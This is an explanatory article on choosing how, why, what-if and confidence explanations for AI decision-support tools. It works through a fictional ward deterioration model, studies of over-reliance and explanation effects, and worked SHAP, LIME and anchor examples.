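# Choosing between how, why, what-if and confidence explanations in AI decision support

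## Decision support and the four kinds of explanation

A decision support system is software that gives a person a prediction or recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Hospitals use such systems to flag patients who may be getting worse, lenders use them to score loan applications, and planners use them to draft staff rosters. Most recent systems contain a machine-learning model, which is a formula whose numbers a computer has fitted to past cases. The formula may have three terms or many billions, and nobody can work out what a formula with billions of terms does by reading it. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field that tries to make these models understandable to their users. Its methods let a designer show four main things alongside the output: how the model works in general, why it gave this output, what it would give if the facts were different, and how likely the output is to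 be correct.

Users have practical reasons to want more than the answer. For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers of AI products at IBM about what their users needed to understand. One designer worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries. Its users wanted to know the reason for a prediction because it determined what they did next. Nobody can do anything about a storm, but a quick phone call may fix a smaller problem. Other users wanted to check an output that looked wrong to them, or to learn where the system tends to fail. This evidence is second-hand, since the designers spoke for their users. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) provides more direct evidence from interviews with nine doctors and research nurses about a hospital model that predicts adverse events. Four of the questions it reports are about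 why the model made its prediction, and one is about the output itself.

In US medicine, the law provides another reason. Software that advises clinicians can stay outside medical-device regulation only if it meets four criteria. The fourth, as listed in the law firm Covington's summary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29, gives the agency's own nonbinding reading of the criteria.

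### A hypothetical ward model

Take a hypothetical hospital ward where a model estimates each patient's risk of deterioration, meaning that the patient becomes ill enough to need urgent treatment within the next 24 hours. The model is fictional and so are its numbers. It has three inputs: breathing rate in breaths per minute, blood lactate in millimoles per liter (lactate builds up when tissues run short of oxygen), and age in years. The formula is:

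log-odds of deterioration = −4 + 0.15 × (breathing rate − 16) + 0.8 × (lactate − 1) + 0.03 × (age − 60)

Log-odds are a way of writing a probability. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 50% chance has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, less likely events have negative log-odds, and more likely events have positive ones. Log-odds suit this kind of formula, which adds up contributions, because they have no minimum or maximum, so any total converts back to a probability between 0 and 100%.

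The patient in the example has a breathing rate of 26, a lactate of 3.0 and an age of 70.

| Term | Calculation | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −4.0 |
| Breathing rate 26 | 0.15 × 10 | +1.5 |
| Lactate 3.0 | 0.8 × 2.0 | +1.6 |
| Age 70 | 0.03 × 10 | +0.3 |
| Total | | −0.6 |

Raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power −0.6 gives odds of 0.55. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 0.55 / 1.55, or about 35%. This is above the ward's alarm threshold of 30%, so the alarm sounds.

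The same increase in log-odds changes the risk by different amounts, depending on the starting risk. A lactate of 3.0 adds 1.6 to the log-odds whatever the other readings are. This raises the risk from about 2% to 8% for someone aged 60 with a breathing rate of 16, but from 10% to 35% for this patient.

### The four types

A *how explanation* describes how the model works across all cases. On the ward's screen it might read, "Risk rises with breathing rate, lactate and age, and the alarm sounds at 30%." The text is the same for every patient, so a nurse could learn it before the shift starts. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, call this a global explanation and use "local" for an explanation of a single case.

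A *why explanation* is local, meaning that it explains what led the model to its output in one case: "The risk is high mainly because lactate is 3.0 and breathing rate is 26; age adds a little." Designers often build it from a feature attribution, which scores each input by how much it pushed the output up or down. The last column of the table above is the simplest kind of attribution.

Users often expect a different output from the one they get. A *why-not explanation*, also called a contrastive explanation, gives the reason for the actual output rather than the expected one. A nurse who thought the patient was stable might read, "The alarm is on, not off, because a lactate of 3.0 raises the risk above 30%." In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of philosophical and psychological research on explanation, Miller (2018) argues that people's why-questions are generally contrastive,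 whether or not they name the alternative. He adds that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event and accept one or two causes instead. The nurse's explanation names only lactate, although breathing rate and age also make the difference between alarm and no alarm. Age barely does, since a 60-year-old with the same readings would have a risk of 29%.

A *what-if explanation* gives the output the model would produce if the user changed particular inputs, for example, "With a lactate of 2.0, the risk would be 20% and there would be no alarm." In a *how-to explanation*, also called counterfactual, the user chooses an output and the software searches for the smallest change of inputs that would produce it. If only lactate can change, and it is given to one decimal place, the explanation would read, "With a lactate of 2.6, there would be no alarm." Both kinds describe the model, and neither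 is evidence that lowering the patient's lactate would make the patient safer.

A *confidence explanation* states how likely the model's output is to be right, or how uncertain the model is: "About 35 in 100 patients with this score deteriorate, so most alarms at this level are false." This statement holds only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. The ward model is a slightly awkward case because its output is already a probability. But the screen shows the same 35% whether that figure rests on thousands of similar past patients or on a dozen.

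### Earlier lists, and who would divide things differently

These types go back to research on context-aware software, programs that sense their user's situation, such as a phone app that infers whether its owner is sitting, standing or walking. In 2009 Brian Lim and Anind Dey described scenarios with such software to people online and collected the questions they would ask about it. Their catalogue covers inputs, outputs, certainty, why, why not, what if and how to. In *Why these Explanations?*, Lim, Yang and colleagues (2019) applied it to machine learning in general and added "when", for explanations that show typical or similar cases. Mohseni and colleagues surveyed 226 papers and arrived at a list of six types.

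| Type | In Lim and colleagues | In Mohseni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How | how to (reading the full set of rules) | how |
| Why | why | why |
| Why-not | why not | why-not |
| What-if | what if | what-if |
| How-to | how to (finding a change that alters the output) | how-to |
| Confidence | certainty | none |
| Outside the four | inputs, outputs, when | what-else |

The last row is easy to misread because Lim and Dey also used the phrase "what else", but for the other outputs a system could have produced, whereas Mohseni and colleagues use "what-else" for similar cases from the training data. Lim and colleagues point out that a user who asks why may really be asking what the inputs were. Inputs and outputs are easy to overlook because they hardly seem to be explanations, but a nurse on the ward who asks why may want to know whether the lactate result is from this morning or yesterday.

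The division into four is a working simplification, and the kinds overlap. Lim and colleagues regard why-not explanations as essentially how-to explanations, at least when they name few enough inputs for the user to see what would have to change. Lim and Dey found that people who wanted to know how a mobile app would behave in a new situation either asked what if or tried the situation out and then asked why. And, as Mohseni and colleagues note, a user who reads enough explanations of single cases may form a picture of the whole model, which is what a how explanation is meant to provide.

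"How" has the least settled meaning of these words. Liao and colleagues and Mohseni and colleagues reserve it for the logic of the whole model. Lim and colleagues (2019) use "how to" for two different things, as the table shows. Miller classes what-if questions as "how" questions because both require the reasoner to imagine a change in the situation and see whether the event still happens. Readers therefore have to check what the participants in an experiment saw before interpreting its results about "how" explanations.

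Researchers disagree about whether confidence counts as a kind of explanation. Miller defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and concludes from psychological research that people get less from a probability than from a cause. On that view, "35 in 100" explains nothing about the patient. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020) treats a model's uncertainty as something that can accompany an explanation, for instance by showing a mortgage approver which applicants the model is unsure about. Liao and colleagues distinguish a narrow sense of explainability, the reasons behind a model's decisions, from a broad one that covers everything that helps people understand the model, including its data and performance. They adopt the broad sense, but still list user questions about performance under a separate heading.

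*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides explanations in yet another way. In its experiment, participants judged factual claims with the help of an AI fact-checker that displayed a verdict and its certainty. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of the uncertainty, and a third got neither. The certainty figure is part of the output in this design, and it may need explaining as much as the verdict does.

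The case for counting confidence among the four is practical. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, found that many systems show users a confidence score or a predicted probability. Even if that number isn't strictly an explanation, it competes with the other explanations for screen space and the user's limited attention, so anyone choosing among them also has to decide whether to show it. The choice matters because the types are poor substitutes for one another in use. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026) reports from earlier research that no single type works well everywhere, and that the task, the user's expertise and the risk all affect which one helps.

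### Reliance, mental effort and two ways of thinking

Over-reliance means following the AI's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting the advice when it is right. A nurse over-relies on an alarm system by relaxing about a sick patient because no alarm has sounded, and under-relies on it by silencing an alarm for a patient who then collapses. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes both from trust, which is an attitude rather than an action, so a person can distrust a system and still have to follow its advice.

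Clinicians make both errors, accepting wrong AI recommendations and rejecting right ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of the research, counted 10 studies out of 57 that described over-reliance or related biases, and found others in which clinicians dismissed alerts or were reluctant to use the system. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) measured both errors in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. They gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 invented cases, each with an AI recommendation, and deliberately made 11 of the recommendations wrong. The participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations, although they reported less trust in them on average, and rejected 16% of the right ones. These rates will not carry over to a real ward, where the share of wrong recommendations is hopefully far lower.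 The rejection rate is also probably a little high, because the researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections.

Explanations can help people avoid either error, but reading them adds to cognitive load, the mental effort that a task and its display demand at one time. People can keep only a few things in mind at once, so an added chart or paragraph may leave less attention for the decision it was meant to support. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), experts tried a rostering tool that displayed the uncertainty in its forecasts. Only five of their 44 comments on that display were positive, and a typical complaint was "Far too much information." A note on how to read the display did not solve the problem.

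Effort also depends on how a person is thinking at the time. Psychologists commonly distinguish fast, intuitive thinking, in which people reach a judgment almost at once, from slow, analytical thinking, in which they work through the evidence step by step. An experienced nurse may see from the door that a patient is in trouble, but needs analytical thinking to check whether lactate or breathing rate contributed more to the 35%.

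People do not switch to careful thinking just because an explanation is on the screen. In the experiment in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation, and then chose again. They spent much less time on the suggestion and its explanation when the suggestion agreed with their first choice. The paper suggests that people who see nothing to question have little interest in how the AI reached its answer. Reading time is only a rough sign of how hard someone is thinking, but if the paper is right about this, an explanation will get little attention when the person and the model have made the same mistake.

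## Deciding what the explanation is for, and whether one is needed

The first step in choosing an explanation is to write down what the user will do after reading it. "Understand the model" is too vague, because every type of explanation helps with that somehow. The task should be as specific as "decide whether to call the doctor to this patient". Most such tasks serve one of five purposes: accepting or rejecting the advice, finding an alternative to it, acting to change an outcome, learning how the system behaves, or justifying a decision to someone else.

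### Matching purposes to types

| What the user must do | Example | Type to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject the advice | A nurse decides whether an alarm justifies calling the doctor | Why, with confidence |
| Find an alternative | A planner rejects a draft roster and needs another | Why-not, then what-if |
| Act to change an outcome | A loan applicant wants to qualify next time | How-to |
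| Learn the system | A new nurse finds out which patients the model tends to flag | How, with what-if for practice |
| Justify a decision | A bank employee tells a customer why the application failed | Why or why-not |

A nurse who has to accept or reject an alarm can compare the model's reasons with what she knows about the patient. If the alarm is based on a lactate of 3.0 and she knows that someone mishandled the blood sample, she has grounds to doubt it. A confidence explanation also shows her how often alarms at this level are false. A how-to explanation ("With a lactate of 2.6, there would be no alarm") would help her less, though it shows that the patient was fairly close to the alarm threshold.

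The planner, by contrast, still needs a roster after rejecting the draft. A why-not explanation shows her which constraint ruled out the roster she expected, perhaps a minimum rest period between shifts. She can then use a what-if explanation to test a change before making it.

How-to explanations suit people who want to change an outcome, but only if the model's output determines that outcome. The loan applicant wants the lender to decide differently, and if the lender follows the model, a change that alters the output also alters the decision. The ward model only predicts the patient's health, so "a lactate of 2.6" is not a treatment target.

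Lim and colleagues start from theories of reasoning and match explanations to three goals in a similar way. People who want to narrow down the causes of an output need to see the inputs or get a why or why-not explanation. People who want to generalize, which here means learning how the system treats similar cases, need certainty figures or examples. People who want to predict or control the system's output need its full set of rules or a how-to or what-if explanation.

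Certainty is meant to help people generalize by letting them build a general picture from likelihoods, such as how likely deterioration is for any patient on the ward, for this patient, and for everyone over 70. Lim and colleagues also describe certainty as a help in deciding how far to trust an output, so it belongs with accepting or rejecting advice as well.

They also wrote in 2019 that they knew of no explanation built from feature attributions that served prediction and control, even though attributions were very popular. In the ward model, for example, lactate contributes +1.6 to the patient's log-odds, and the total would have to fall by about 0.25 to stop the alarm, but the nurse can't tell from those two numbers which lactate reading would stop it. She could work it out if she also knew that each extra unit of lactate adds 0.8. In a model where the effect of lactate depends on its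 level and on the other inputs, there would be no single rate for her to use.

Lim and colleagues' map of purposes to explanation types comes from a position paper, so it is based on argument, not on an experiment comparing the types. The mobile-app users Lim and Dey studied also chose different types for the same task. Matching a type to a purpose therefore gives a first guess to test.

One screen may also have to serve several purposes. *Designing effective explainable AI* (Maathuis et al., 2026) examined explanations for two financial tasks, business lending and the detection of fraudulent car-insurance claims. Seven experts rated possible goals for an explanation of a single decision from zero to two stars. Helping people understand how to change a decision had the highest average, 1.8. Prompting users to act, for instance by verifying information, averaged 1.7. Enabling users to explain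 the decision to the person affected and reducing over-reliance both averaged 1.5, and increasing users' confidence in their decisions averaged 1.3. Reducing over-reliance can conflict with increasing confidence, because a more confident reader may check less. Writing down the purpose makes a team notice such conflicts before it starts designing.

### What people ask, and what experts tell them

Listening to users' questions seems the natural way to find out what they need, and many of those questions are about why. Most of the questions from the hospital interviews described earlier were why questions. In Lim and Dey's research on context-aware software, more participants asked for why explanations than for any other type (48 of 250, or 19%).

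Professional explainers behave quite differently. *How the Experts Do It* (Dodge, Penney and colleagues, 2017) studied 16 commentators across ten tournament games of StarCraft II, in which two players build armies and fight in real time. It sorted their 1,024 explanations by the question or questions each one answered.

| Question answered | Number of explanations |
|---|---|
| What is happening? | 595 |
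| What could happen? | 376 |
| How should one play? | 233 |
| How good was that action? | 112 |
| Why did the player do that? | 27 |
| Why didn't the player do something else? | 6 |

Dodge and colleagues give two possible causes for the shortage of why answers. The viewers may have known the game well enough that the players' moves rarely surprised them. Or they may have wanted reasons that the commentators had no time to give, since a why answer has to connect an earlier event to the present one while the game goes on. The commentators also gave some reasons indirectly. One remarked that enemy units across the map mean a player needs more fighters and therefore fewer workers, which explained, before anyone asked, why the player was not building workers.

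The 3% is a share of the explanations that commentators offered, while the 19% is a share of the people who asked for a type. Nobody asked the viewers what they wanted, and commentators are paid partly to entertain. Even so, the study is a reason not to put a why explanation next to every output just because users say they want one. Lim and colleagues note that people usually seek explanations when something unexpected happens or when they are watching for an important event. A nurse who expected the alarm may only need to know what has changed since the last reading, while one who didn't expect it needs the reasons. A button that reveals the reasons could serve both.

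### How much an explanation adds to the advice

If an explanation is meant to help people accept good advice and reject bad advice, researchers can test directly whether people decide better with it. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 experiments from 27 articles. Participants made yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a borrower would repay a loan, a mushroom was edible or a hotel review was fake. Haag compared the share of correct answers between groups and expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores are spread.

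People who received AI advice with an explanation did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76, with 4,589 participants), but better than people who received AI advice alone by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16, with 7,706 participants). If individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, these gains would be about 8 points and a little over 1 point. The advice itself clearly contributes most of the gain, though subtracting one figure from the other gives only a rough estimate of how much, because they come from partly different sets of experiments. A smaller 2022 meta-analysis of nine articles also found little added benefit from explanations.

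The overall gain of 0.09 may be too high. Haag graded the experiments for risk of bias, meaning weaknesses in method that could distort the result, such as unclear random assignment or removing participants after the experiment had begun. Explanations added 0.28 in the high-risk experiments, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns, and 0.05 in the low-risk ones, where the gain was small enough to be chance. The low-risk label is a little generous, since it includes experiments whose only fault was not registering a study plan in advance. Without the high-risk experiments, the overall gain drops to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant.

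A team that wants only more accurate decisions can therefore reasonably show the advice without an explanation. It would probably gain more by improving the model than by explaining it. If it does add an explanation, it may never find out whether the explanation helped, because detecting a gain of 0.09 takes a very large test.

Haag's result is weak evidence about the other four purposes. The meta-analysis excluded experiments in which participants had to predict the model's output, which is one way to test whether they have learned the system. It also excluded experiments in which the explanation came after the task, to help with the next one. It measured only accuracy, not whether an explanation saved time or made a decision easier to defend. For some purposes, the task itself requires an explanation. A loan applicant who is told only "no" cannot learn what to change, even if the decision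 is accurate. A company that wants its clinical software to meet the US criterion on independent review needs to provide some explanation, even if it doesn't make clinicians more accurate.

### Whether the type makes a difference

Haag also compared types of explanation, again using people with AI advice alone as the control group.

| Type | Gain in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
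|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The differences between the three rows could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49), so the table doesn't show that feature attribution is the best type, even though only its interval excludes zero. Its interval is the narrowest because far more experiments used it. For counterfactuals, the data are compatible with either a gain or a loss of 0.2, so their effect is still mostly unknown.

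The rows also don't map well onto how, why, what-if and confidence explanations. Haag's attribution row combines how and why explanations. The counterfactual row includes "anchors", rules that name inputs sufficient to keep the output unchanged, which is roughly the opposite of a how-to explanation. What-if and confidence explanations have no rows of their own. Some control groups saw a confidence score with the prediction, while others saw only the prediction. If the scores help people, they make the explanations look less useful by comparison, and the rows don't show the scores' own effect.

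Herm (2023), in *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, tested types of explanation separately and found large differences between them. The analysis covers 246 medical students who looked at chest X-rays and decided whether the patient had COVID-19. Each student judged one X-ray without an explanation and one with each of five types, then rated the mental effort from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high).

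| Explanation | Correct answers | Average time (seconds) | Median effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 72.6 | 6 |
| How | 55% | 51.7 | 5 |
| How-to | 65% | 49.8 | 5 |
| Similar examples | 68% | 60.1 | 4 |
| Why-not | 81% | 38.9 | 3 |
| Why | 87% | 34.5 | 2 |

The why explanation marked the part of the image that influenced the model's output. Students were more accurate with it than with any other type, and took less than half as long as they did with no explanation. Haag's rules exclude experiments like this one, in which every participant sees every type, because what people learn under one condition can affect their performance under the next.

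These figures are seriously limited because Herm reports no case in which the model was wrong. The model classified 96% of its validation images correctly, and Herm leaves whether users can detect its errors to later research. The scores therefore cannot separate students who judged better from students who followed whatever the explanation suggested. Suppose that why explanations lead people to agree with a model 87% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, and that how explanations do so 55% of the time. When the model is wrong, readers of why explanations would then be right in only 13% of cases, against 45% for readers of how explanations. The type with the best score would do worst when a human check is most valuable. Herm, too, suspects that the easier explanations encouraged over-reliance.

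Students without an explanation scored 49%, about what guessing would give on a yes/no question. If they had seen a correct verdict, they could have scored much higher by copying it, so this condition was probably closer to having no AI help than to having unexplained advice. The 38-point gain from why explanations would then be more comparable to Haag's 0.52 than to the 0.09.

The differences between explanation types do not depend on that baseline, but they could partly reflect which images were used. Each type was tested on only two X-rays, one infected and one healthy, and each student saw one of the two. Herm asked a physician to check that the tasks were equally difficult, but a slightly easier pair of images would still have made a type look better than it was.

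### Cognitive fit

Cognitive fit theory, which Iris Vessey proposed in 1991 in an analysis of research on graphs and tables, may help to reconcile the two sets of results. As Haag describes it, people solve a problem with a mental picture that they form from both the task and the display. They form it easily if the display suits the thinking that the task requires. Otherwise, they have to translate between the display and the task, which takes effort and can cause mistakes. A nurse can see from a line graph whether lactate is rising, while with a table she has to compare the numbers one by one, but the table is better for finding the exact value at 6 a.m.

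The students had to find signs of disease in a chest image, and the why explanation marked part of that image. The how explanation described the model in general, so students had to work out what it implied for the image. The how-to explanation asked them to think about an image that differed from the real one. If this is why the explanations ranked as they did, the ranking could change with another task. A new nurse who wants to predict which patients will set off the alarm might learn more from the ward model's general rule than from the reasons for one alarm. Haag's averages would then be small because they combine tasks that suit a type of explanation with tasks that don't, which Haag finds plausible.

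However, Haag's own data support the idea only modestly. If fit mattered a lot, the effect of explanations should vary widely from task to task. Haag found more variation than chance would produce, but most of it came from five of the 68 comparisons with AI advice alone. Without those five, the average gain was 0.10 and the remaining variation was small. Leaving out extreme results always makes the rest look more alike, so this does not rule out an effect of fit, but it leaves less variation that fit could explain.

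The theory is also easy to apply after the fact. Two of the articles in the meta-analysis, one on mushrooms and one on objects and dog breeds, found that similar examples helped people more than markings on the image did. Herm found the reverse, also with images. Someone who already knows the results can probably find a difference between the tasks that accounts for both, but testing the theory would require predicting before the experiment which type suits which task. Haag notes that many experiments compare types without considering how well they match the task.

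A simpler account explains most of the difference between Haag's and Herm's results. Herm's students apparently had no useful advice without an explanation, and the model was apparently always right. Haag's control groups already had the advice, so an explanation had less to add. Fit may still be part of the reason the students did better with why explanations than with how explanations.

Designers can perhaps best use the theory to inspect a screen. For the screen on the ward, the designer would list each step the nurse has to take between reading the explanation and deciding whether to call the doctor. If the explanation is "Lactate 3.0, breathing rate 26", she can check both values right away. If it is a chart of how risk varies with lactate across all patients, she first has to find this patient on the curve and then work out what the position means.

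Such an inspection has to cover the layout as well as the type, because two designs of the same type can differ a great deal. Maathuis tested this with three underwriters at a business lender and three consultants at an insurance company. For each of four types (feature importance, counterfactuals, similar cases and decision rules), they compared designs in pairs, nearly always from a set of five. They tended to prefer the designs they rated as easy to use, with correlations of about 0.5 at both companies. Ratings of trustworthiness correlated much less with preference, at about 0.2. With three people per company, these results are only suggestive.

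Two consultants, a compliance officer and a developer then each divided 100 imaginary dollars among the designs of each type. Their preferences differed from those of the staff. One design for similar cases placed the current case beside three others on a colored risk scale. It came last at both companies but received $47.50 on average in the workshop, the most of any design of its type. Maathuis concludes that end-users tend to prefer short, visual explanations, while other stakeholders often want more complete ones. A team that lets its compliance officer choose the screen may therefore get one that the underwriters dislike.

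The experiment did not compare the four types with one another or measure anyone's decisions, and one of its results shows the risk of relying on preference alone. The insurance consultants' favorite design for similar cases showed the boundary between outcomes as a wave. The model made hard yes-or-no decisions, but the wave suggested a soft, uncertain boundary and confused people during the evaluation. Asking users what the wave meant would have revealed this problem, while asking only which design they liked would not have.

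## How and why explanations

How and why explanations can come from the same numbers. In the ward model, each extra unit of lactate adds 0.8 to any patient's log-odds, which is part of how the model works. For this patient, lactate adds 1.6 in total, and that is part of why the alarm is sounding.

How and why explanations serve different needs. A how explanation helps people learn the system and predict what it will do, because someone who knows the model's weights can work out the risk it would assign to a future patient. It also supports audits, since a safety committee can see that the model adds risk for age and decide whether it should. A why explanation helps a nurse check one alarm against what she knows about the patient.

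### Describing the whole model

A complete how explanation of the ward model consists of its weights (0.15 per breath per minute, 0.8 per unit of lactate and 0.03 per year of age), its starting value and its alarm threshold. Comparing the weights directly is misleading because their units differ. Age has the smallest weight, but being 90 instead of 60 adds 0.9, more than one unit of lactate does. A designer can make the weights comparable by stating that one unit of lactate counts as much as about 5 breaths per minute or 27 years of age.

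Global feature importance gives each input one number for how much it matters across many patients, often the average size of its contribution, ignoring the sign. Suppose the ward's patients typically differ from the formula's starting point by 5 breaths per minute, 1.0 unit of lactate and 15 years. The typical contributions are then 0.75, 0.8 and 0.45. These numbers depend on the patients as well as the formula. On a ward where everyone is about 60, age would have almost no importance, although its weight would be the same. Importance scores also have no direction, so a nurse can't tell from them whether a high reading raises or lowers the risk.

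A how explanation can also take the form of rules, such as "The alarm sounds if lactate is at least 2.5 and breathing rate is at least 24." A decision tree arranges such tests in branches, so each result determines the next test. If the model is itself a tree, the rules describe it exactly. For the ward model, the rules would be a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the real one but would sometimes give different results. For example, a 70-year-old with a lactate of 6.0 and a breathing rate of 18 has a risk of 65%, but the rule predicts no alarm.

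A chart of the decision boundary avoids this error by showing exactly where the output changes. For a 70-year-old, the ward's alarm starts at a breathing rate of about 35 if lactate is 1.0, about 24 if it is 3.0 and about 19 if it is 4.0. These points lie on a straight line, and every patient above it sets off the alarm. But the chart can show only two inputs, so a different age needs a different line, and a model with 50 inputs would need many charts.

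Some useful facts about a model are not in its formula. The ward's screen could show that developers trained the model on adults at two city hospitals, that it predicts deterioration within 24 hours, and that it is unreliable for patients on ventilators, because the machine sets their breathing rate. A nurse can apply the ventilator warning without doing any arithmetic. For a model with billions of terms, a plain account of its training data, purpose and known weaknesses may be most of what a designer can honestly offer as a how explanation.

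### Rules or weights

Earlier experiments had conflicting results on whether people understand rules or weights better. To find out why, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026, *Rules or Weights?*) studied how people reason with each. They asked 24 students to think aloud while predicting how an AI would classify wines or mushrooms, and then while changing one attribute to reverse the classification.

The students used seven strategies. Some students given weights predicted the output by roughly multiplying and adding the numbers, while others noted only each weight's sign and whether the attribute looked high or low. Students given rules followed the tree from the top. When asked to reverse the output, students with weights either calculated the change they needed or guessed it from their sense of which attributes mattered. Those with rules changed a value enough to cross one of the tree's thresholds.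 Students with either kind of explanation sometimes repeated a change they had made before, whether or not it suited the new case.

An online experiment with 340 people then measured how accurately they predicted the AI's output with and without the explanation on the screen. With the rules on the screen, people were right 79% of the time for mushrooms and 75% for wines. From memory, they were right 64% of the time for both, compared with 50% for guessing. People who had learned weights did about as well from memory as with the weights on the screen.

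Neither weights nor rules were better in every case. People working from memory did better with weights for wines (72% against 64%), while people with the explanation in view did better with rules for mushrooms (79% against 66%). Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that rules suited the mushrooms because the relationships in those data were less linear, but the mushroom tree was also slightly smaller. Reversing the output was harder with both forms, and people again did better with weights for wines (44% against 27%).

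These results describe people who can already follow such explanations, because a comprehension test excluded another 300 people. The paper also estimates how often people used each strategy. For example, it estimates that 43% of attempts to reverse an output with rules repeated an earlier change. These estimates are less certain than the accuracy figures because they come from a simulation fitted to people's answers.

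For the ward, the choice depends partly on whether the nurse has to remember the explanation from before her shift. If she does, weights are the better first guess, perhaps in words: "Lactate counts most per unit, and all three inputs raise the risk." Rules are more useful if they stay on the screen and the model changes its output at fixed thresholds, which the ward model doesn't do.

### Dividing one output among the inputs

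A why explanation built from contributions needs a reference case to compare the patient with. The natural one here has a breathing rate of 16, a lactate of 1 and an age of 60, because these values make all three terms of the formula zero. This reference patient has log-odds of −4, or a risk of 1.8%. The real patient has log-odds of −0.6, which is 3.4 higher. Lactate contributes 1.6 of that difference, breathing rate 1.5 and age 0.3.

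The division is easy because the formula only adds. In most machine-learning models, the effect of one input depends on the others, so its contribution depends on which inputs have already changed. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a similar problem in 1953, that of dividing a joint payoff fairly among the players in a game. SHAP, a widely used method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, applies his solution to models. The contribution of input i is:

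φ(i) = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and S is any set of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the patient's values and the rest have the reference values. The last bracket is the change in output from switching input i to the patient's value after the inputs in S have been switched. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S are switched before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average effect of switching input i from its reference value to the patient's value, over all orders of switching the inputs.

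In log-odds, lactate adds 1.6 in every order, so its Shapley value is 1.6. If the screen shows probabilities instead, the order matters:

| Inputs already switched | Risk before lactate | Risk after lactate | Rise in points | Share of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.3% | 6.5 | 1/3 |
| Breathing rate | 7.6% | 28.9% | 21.3 | 1/6 |
| Age | 2.4% | 10.9% | 8.5 | 1/6 |
| Breathing rate and age | 10.0% | 35.4% | 25.5 | 1/3 |

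The rises come from unrounded risks and average 15.6 percentage points when weighted by the shares. The same calculation gives 14.8 points for breathing rate and 3.2 for age, and the three averages add up to 33.6, the full rise from 1.8% to 35.4%. The number of combinations to compute grows from eight with three inputs to more than a billion with 30, so software usually estimates the values from a sample or uses a shortcut that suits the type of model.

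The designer chooses the reference, and a different choice can change the attributions. Suppose the designer compares the patient with the ward's average patient, who has a breathing rate of 22, a lactate of 2.0 and an age of 75. Lactate now contributes 0.8, breathing rate 0.6 and age −0.15. Age has gone from raising the risk to lowering it, although neither the patient nor the model has changed. A screen that shows attributions should therefore name the reference.

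Attribution is harder when inputs are correlated. Sick patients often have both a high lactate and a high breathing rate, but the Shapley calculation also uses the model's risk estimate for someone with a lactate of 3.0 and a normal breathing rate. If the training data contained few such patients, a complex model's estimate for them may be meaningless, but the Shapley value still includes it in the average.

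One remedy is to fill in each unswitched input with the value expected from the inputs already switched, but this can give credit to an input that the model does not use. Suppose that the record also contains heart rate, which is not in the ward model's formula, and that the expected lactate given this patient's heart rate alone is 2.0. Switching heart rate first raises the expected log-odds by 0.8, and switching it after lactate adds nothing, so its average contribution is 0.4. Lactate's falls from 1.6 to 1.2. This attribution is reasonable if the question is how informative each reading is about the risk, but misleading if a nurse wants to know which readings the model used.

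Correlation can also make the weights unstable. If two inputs nearly always rise together, it is hard to tell from the data which one matters, and two equally accurate models may divide the effect between the inputs quite differently.

### Surrogates, rule traces and contrasts

A local surrogate explains one output by imitating the model only near that case. LIME, published in 2016, is the best-known method. It makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most similar copies the most weight. Near the ward patient, such a formula would add about 18 percentage points of risk per unit of lactate, but near the reference patient it would add only 1.4. Each figure is correct only near its own patient. These figures are rates of change, whereas Shapley values are shares of a total. In a complex model, the rates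 can vary with how much the copies differ from the original.

A rule trace lists the tests that one case passed in a decision tree: "Lactate is at least 2.5, and breathing rate is at least 24, so the alarm sounds." The trace is the full reason for the alarm if the tree is the model itself, but if the tree is a surrogate, the trace may list tests that the real model never used. An anchor rule for the ward patient would be "lactate at least 3.0, breathing rate at least 26 and age at least 62", which guarantees an alarm. The rule needs the age condition because the alarm would not sound for a 60-year-old with the same readings.

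The reference can also come from what the user expected, which gives a why-not explanation. Suppose the alarm surprises the nurse because a patient in the next bed, also aged 70 and breathing at 26, has not set one off. That patient has a lactate of 1.5 and a risk of 14%. With that patient as the reference, breathing rate and age contribute nothing and lactate contributes 1.2, so the explanation can be one sentence: "This patient's lactate is 3.0, not 1.5." The arithmetic is the same as before, but matching the reference to the nurse's expectation makes the explanation shorter and probably more useful.

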